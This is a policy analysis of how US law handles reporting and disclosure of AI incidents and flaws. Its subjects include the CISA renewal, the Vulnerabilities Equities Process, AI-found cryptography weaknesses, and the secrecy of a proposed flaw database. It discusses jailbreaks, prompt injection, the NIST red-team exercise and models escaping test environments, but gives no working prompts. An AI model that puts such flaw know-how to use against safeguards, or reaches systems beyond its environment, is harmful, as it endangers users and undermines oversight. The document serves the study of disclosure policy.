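The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 runs only until 11 December 2026. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) describes the short extensions that followed the law's original ten-year term, the first to 30 January 2026. After another brief lapse, Congress extended the law to the end of September, and then to December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law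 through December* (2026).

The renewal in the House's defence bill would last until 2035. It would also define AI, update the sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The definition of AI would help only if Congress also wrote it into the definition of a threat indicator.

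Government funding also runs out on 11 December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that would keep the government open and might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Thune wanted to release the text that weekend, but the two parties were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. If the defence bill is left out of the combined bill, Congress could attach another short extension to the funding bill, as it has before.

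The damage a lapse would do is hard to predict. Trade associations seeking the law's renewal say Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk", but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the lapse of autumn 2025 seemed to have had a limited effect on actual sharing. That lapse lasted about six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law, which it did retroactively. An indefinite lapse could be worse. Still, the episode suggests that companies share for reasons other than legal protection, such as to receive warnings in return.

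### What the AI task force discussed in November

The task force met again on 12 November. Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA. The members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. This went beyond the October mandate by including vulnerabilities as well as attacks, but only for infrastructure operators, not AI developers.

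*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relays a fuller account from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed official. Task force members urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. They thought the standards agencies use to decide when to act against a company might be outdated and might discourage reporting.

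In October the same group had threatened companies with unspecified consequences. The change is sensible if the aim is to hear about more incidents, but a general limit on liability would give a company that was careless with its agents the same relief as one that was unlucky, and the people it harmed might have less recourse. Agencies could reduce these problems by protecting only what a company reports, and only if it reports on time, while leaving it liable for the harm itself.

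The administration's other main instrument is an accord on AI that six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with President Trump in September. It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Controls meant to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly could help with late detection. The milestones the White House announced do not include a deadline for reporting.

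### The case against compulsion

Compulsory reporting could produce too many reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reads the FRONTIER Act as requiring a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment, even if it causes no harm. The commentary also argues that escapes will keep happening because no networked environment can be made truly secure. If every minor escape had to be reported, officials could miss a serious one.

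A duty to report flaws would be worse than voluntary reporting. Under the definition in H.R. 9333, almost any wrong answer could count as an AI flaw. That is manageable in a voluntary scheme, where nobody has to report trivial cases, but a developer facing daily fines would report those too.

Narrowing what triggers a report would solve most of this. Developers could have 72 hours to report an agent that reached someone else's system, and could summarise contained escapes every few months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act already uses periodic summaries for assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU requires reports of flaws only once they are exploited, which excludes nearly everything that researchers find in the laboratory.

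Compulsory reporting might also make companies more cautious about what they write down. If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, its lawyers have a motive to discourage staff from looking too closely. Reports might become short and defensive, whereas a voluntary call to a trusted official would have been frank. The July text adds to this worry because it lets state attorneys general both receive the reports and sue over breaches of the reporting rules.

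Congress addressed this problem in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, which bars people from using a company's report as evidence against it in court but lets CISA demand information from companies that fail to report. A similar rule for AI developers would make reporting safer than staying silent. Companies could still avoid learning about their own incidents, so the rule would work better alongside outside audits and a requirement to keep logs.

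The security objection is the hardest to answer. A government office that received every unfixed jailbreak and prompt injection would be a valuable target for thieves, a point critics of Gold Eagle have already made about ordinary bugs. The danger is greater for AI flaws that have no complete fix, because stolen information about them stays useful for longer.

Reports of incidents and exploited flaws carry less of this risk, because somebody has already used the method. The EU's 24-hour warning can also be brief, so a developer could name the affected product and the kind of harm, and leave out the working prompt until investigators need it. These precautions would not make a compulsory register of unexploited flaws safe, but of the rules discussed here, only China's would create one.

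The evidence supports compulsory reporting of serious incidents and of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and voluntary reporting of the rest. The United States has partial rules for incidents but nothing comparable for exploited flaws in commercial AI products. Adding such a rule would place little extra burden on companies that sell in Europe, because they must already prepare these reports for the authorities there. Until Congress acts, European officials may learn before CISA that attackers are exploiting an American AI product.

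## When to publish an AI flaw, and what the government may keep secret

Whoever receives a report of an AI flaw must also decide how much to disclose, and when. For ordinary software, the answer is nearly always to publish eventually, because users can then protect themselves. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library. It let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. After the disclosure, administrators could install a corrected version and change their keys. Attackers learned of the bug too, but they could not use it against patched servers.

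The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw is based on the assumption that a patch will exist. Once a patch is released, secrecy would not protect users for long, since attackers can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what changed.

### Why AI flaws upset the timetable

Publishing a prompt injection does not give users a complete fix, but they can use advice on containing it, such as cutting the assistant off from outside email. The exact wording of the hostile text mainly helps attackers, unless the vendor has already blocked the method. Microsoft had changed its servers before it published the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, so the details did its customers little harm.

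Users gain even less from reading about a jailbreak, because it is the user who carries it out. The people who need the method are developers and the researchers who check their defences.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to choose one publication date that suits competitors who work at different speeds. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about the jailbreak strings they found in 2023 before publishing the full method. They argued that any determined team could have found it. The companies could block those strings quickly, but anyone could use the method to find new ones.

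There may never be a safe date to publish a flaw in an open-weight model, because nobody can correct the copies that people have already downloaded. But permanent secrecy is also harmful, because a contractor whose bid-summarising tool contains the flawed model cannot defend the tool without knowing about the flaw.

| Option | Who learns what | Suits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full detail | Everyone gets the method and a working example | Flaws the vendor has fixed on its own servers | Attackers can use it on any unfixed copy |
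| General description | Everyone learns which products are at risk and how to limit the damage | Prompt injections, open-weight models | Outsiders cannot check the claim, and may guess the rest |
| Restricted sharing | Affected developers and selected researchers get the method | Jailbreaks of several companies' models | Someone has to choose the insiders, and insiders may leak |
| Delayed release | Everyone gets the method after a date or an event | Flaws that developers can make much harder to exploit | Waiting does not protect copies already in use |

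A finder can combine these options. For most AI-specific flaws, it seems best to publish a general description early, share the working prompt with developers, and make the prompt public once they have hardened their models. Severe flaws in open-weight models may justify withholding the prompt for much longer.

Officials can also keep findings secret for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at an exercise that NIST ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's open-weight Llama model, for example, gave out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with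 the matter told Wired that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Company representatives attended, so some developers probably learned of the results, but most organisations running their own copies of Llama would not have.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

Intelligence agencies have a further reason for secrecy. They break into foreign computers using zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Reporting a flaw to the maker protects Americans who use the product, but the agency can no longer exploit the flaw.

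The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from around 2010, but few people outside government knew of it until Heartbleed. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it, which the agency denied. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, responded by listing questions officials ask, including how widely people use the product, how badly the government needs the intelligence it could get from the flaw, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether anyone can patch it. Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, called the process "biased toward responsibly disclosing the vulnerability".

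The current charter is the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), dated 15 November of that year. It makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Ten bodies sit on its Equities Review Board:

- the Departments of Commerce, Defense (including the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury
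- the CIA
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Office of Management and Budget

A White House official directs the process and the NSA acts as its secretariat. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it, and the secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree with the submitting agency's recommendation or claim an interest. If the agencies still disagree after discussion, the board votes, and an agency that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council. The board weighs the danger to users, the flaw's value for operations, the risk to relations with industry and the effect on foreign partners. If it decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

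Critics think the process leaves too much room for secrecy. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in a Columbia University journal, concludes that the NSA probably did not directly violate the president's policy by keeping flaws in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet security products secret, because the policy had important loopholes. The 2017 charter still exempts flaws covered by non-disclosure agreements and similar arrangements with partners.

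### Whether the process covers AI models

The government does not appear to have said publicly that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers weaknesses in AI models. Its charter applies to vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to cover a prompt injection that makes an office assistant leak files. Jailbreaks are less clearly covered, because the charter excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way, and an agency could argue that a jailbreak is such a misuse.

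The process has a different gap for open-weight models. A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, and the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. This makes sense for ordinary software, where a vendor that knows about a flaw can be expected to patch it. But downloaded copies of an open-weight model can keep a weakness for years after the developer learns of it. An intelligence agency could exploit the weakness in foreign copies without the board ever having to weigh the danger to American organisations running the same model.

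The exception for non-disclosure agreements could cover weaknesses that government testers find during confidential early access to models under Executive Order 14409.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because AI will discover so many vulnerabilities. Michael Daniel, the second author, defended the existing process in 2014. The security company Rapid7 has also called for the process to be updated, and *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort. These proposals respond to the number of flaws AI can find. Any revision would also be a chance to settle whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models themselves.

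### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The clearest recent test of government secrecy involves flaws that AI found but that are not in AI systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models.

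Anthropic had handled two earlier sets of findings more openly. Its July post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The second set of findings was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic showed drafts to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing on 30 November. The attack needs a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*.

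Even that short period of restricted sharing went badly. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that a man who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled fingerprint of the paper's title on 29 November, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. Rumours that AI had broken internet encryption were already spreading, and one critic, Elliot Glazer, blamed them on the weeks of secrecy. Mowshowitz replies that people were wrong to assume there was nothing beyond the harmless lattice result.

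On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and did not say which cryptography was affected. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), separate NSA guidance told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

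That guidance gave outsiders a clue to the secret finding. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that the finding might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one of those curves, P-256. Defenders have to know what to replace, so useful advice also shows attackers where to look. A warning about an AI flaw would have the same problem if it told agencies to stop letting an AI assistant read one particular kind of document.

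Vaguer advice also has drawbacks. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms. Soghoian worries that a panicked, badly planned replacement of encryption could be expensive and take important systems down. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

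### The request for a pause

AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any such work limited to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. The companies restricted access to the findings, decided not to publish their methods, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and AFP took their statement to mean that the research was continuing.

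Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that experts need time to assess a dangerous discovery and prepare a response. It also argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and adversaries can continue the research if American companies stop.

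Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but people without that connection agree with her. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, often a critic of the AI industry, wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze (2026)). Two competing companies also found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her view. Knodel (2026) agrees in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to disclose.

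Waiting to publish is also risky because, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out, thieves could steal a method that a company is holding back.

Goldwasser's case against slowing research applies equally to AI flaws, because one team can usually find a jailbreak that another has found. Her case for delaying publication is harder to apply to them, because no developer can say when jailbreaks will end. In cryptography, replacement algorithms already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Delay there has a purpose and a rough end date, although spies may already have copied data they will be able to read later.

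Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not apply to attacks on cryptographic mathematics. The charter is built around telling a vendor, and an algorithm has no vendor in the usual sense. Even if the process did apply, it would govern only what the government does with its own knowledge, and Anthropic and OpenAI hold the methods themselves. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, but no published rules appear to cover such consultations or guarantee the civilian departments a say. A company that found a dangerous jailbreak affecting its rivals' models would be in the same position.

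### Who could read a federal database of AI flaws

These questions would arise for every entry in the database proposed in H.R. 9333. The bill leaves disclosure norms to the groups that NIST convenes and has no confidentiality clause. The CVE list avoids most of the problem because its records are public and coordinators keep unfixed flaws in private cases outside the list.

An AI database could have a public and a restricted part. The public part would list the affected models, the type of flaw, its severity and ways to contain it. The restricted part would hold working prompts and be open to affected developers, the CERT Coordination Center and approved testers. Companies that build products on someone else's model also need the prompts to test their own copies, but giving thousands of them access would almost guarantee a leak. NIST or a university could run the tests for them.

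Intelligence agencies are the most sensitive case, because researchers would be reluctant to report flaws to a database that the NSA could search for ways into foreign systems. The Equities Process would be a weak safeguard, since developers would already know about many of the flaws in the database. Congress could let the NSA read the entries for defensive purposes only.

The charter's annual review is a better starting point for deciding how long an entry stays restricted than a fixed deadline, which would suit hosted models more than open-weight ones. Each year someone would have to justify keeping a prompt secret, and the restriction would end early if attackers were already using the method or someone else had published it. A maximum term, renewable only for severe flaws, would make it harder to suppress embarrassing results, as NIST reportedly did with its 139 jailbreaks and other bypasses.

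Finally, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, and an agency may refuse only under one of the Act's exemptions. The existing ones fit AI flaws poorly:

- The exemption for classified information would cover a secret entry, but developers and academics without security clearances could not read it either.
- The exemption for confidential business information could protect a developer's report on its own model, but probably not a student's report of a jailbreak.
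- The exemption for law enforcement records does not suit NIST, which is not a law enforcement agency.
- Agencies once used the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold sensitive security information, but the Supreme Court ended that in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*.

Another exemption applies when a separate statute requires secrecy. The 2015 information-sharing law is one such statute, but it may not cover jailbreaks and could soon lapse.

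H.R. 9333 would therefore need its own exemption. A narrow exemption could protect working prompts and the identities of people who report flaws, and leave the rest of each record open to requests. If Congress exempted the whole database, NIST could withhold a report simply because a company or a minister disliked it.

The bill allows a university to run the system, so Congress would also have to decide what happens in that case. The Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and generally does not cover a grant recipient's records unless an agency has obtained or controls them. A private university might therefore be able to refuse every request, while a public one could have to answer them under its state's records law.
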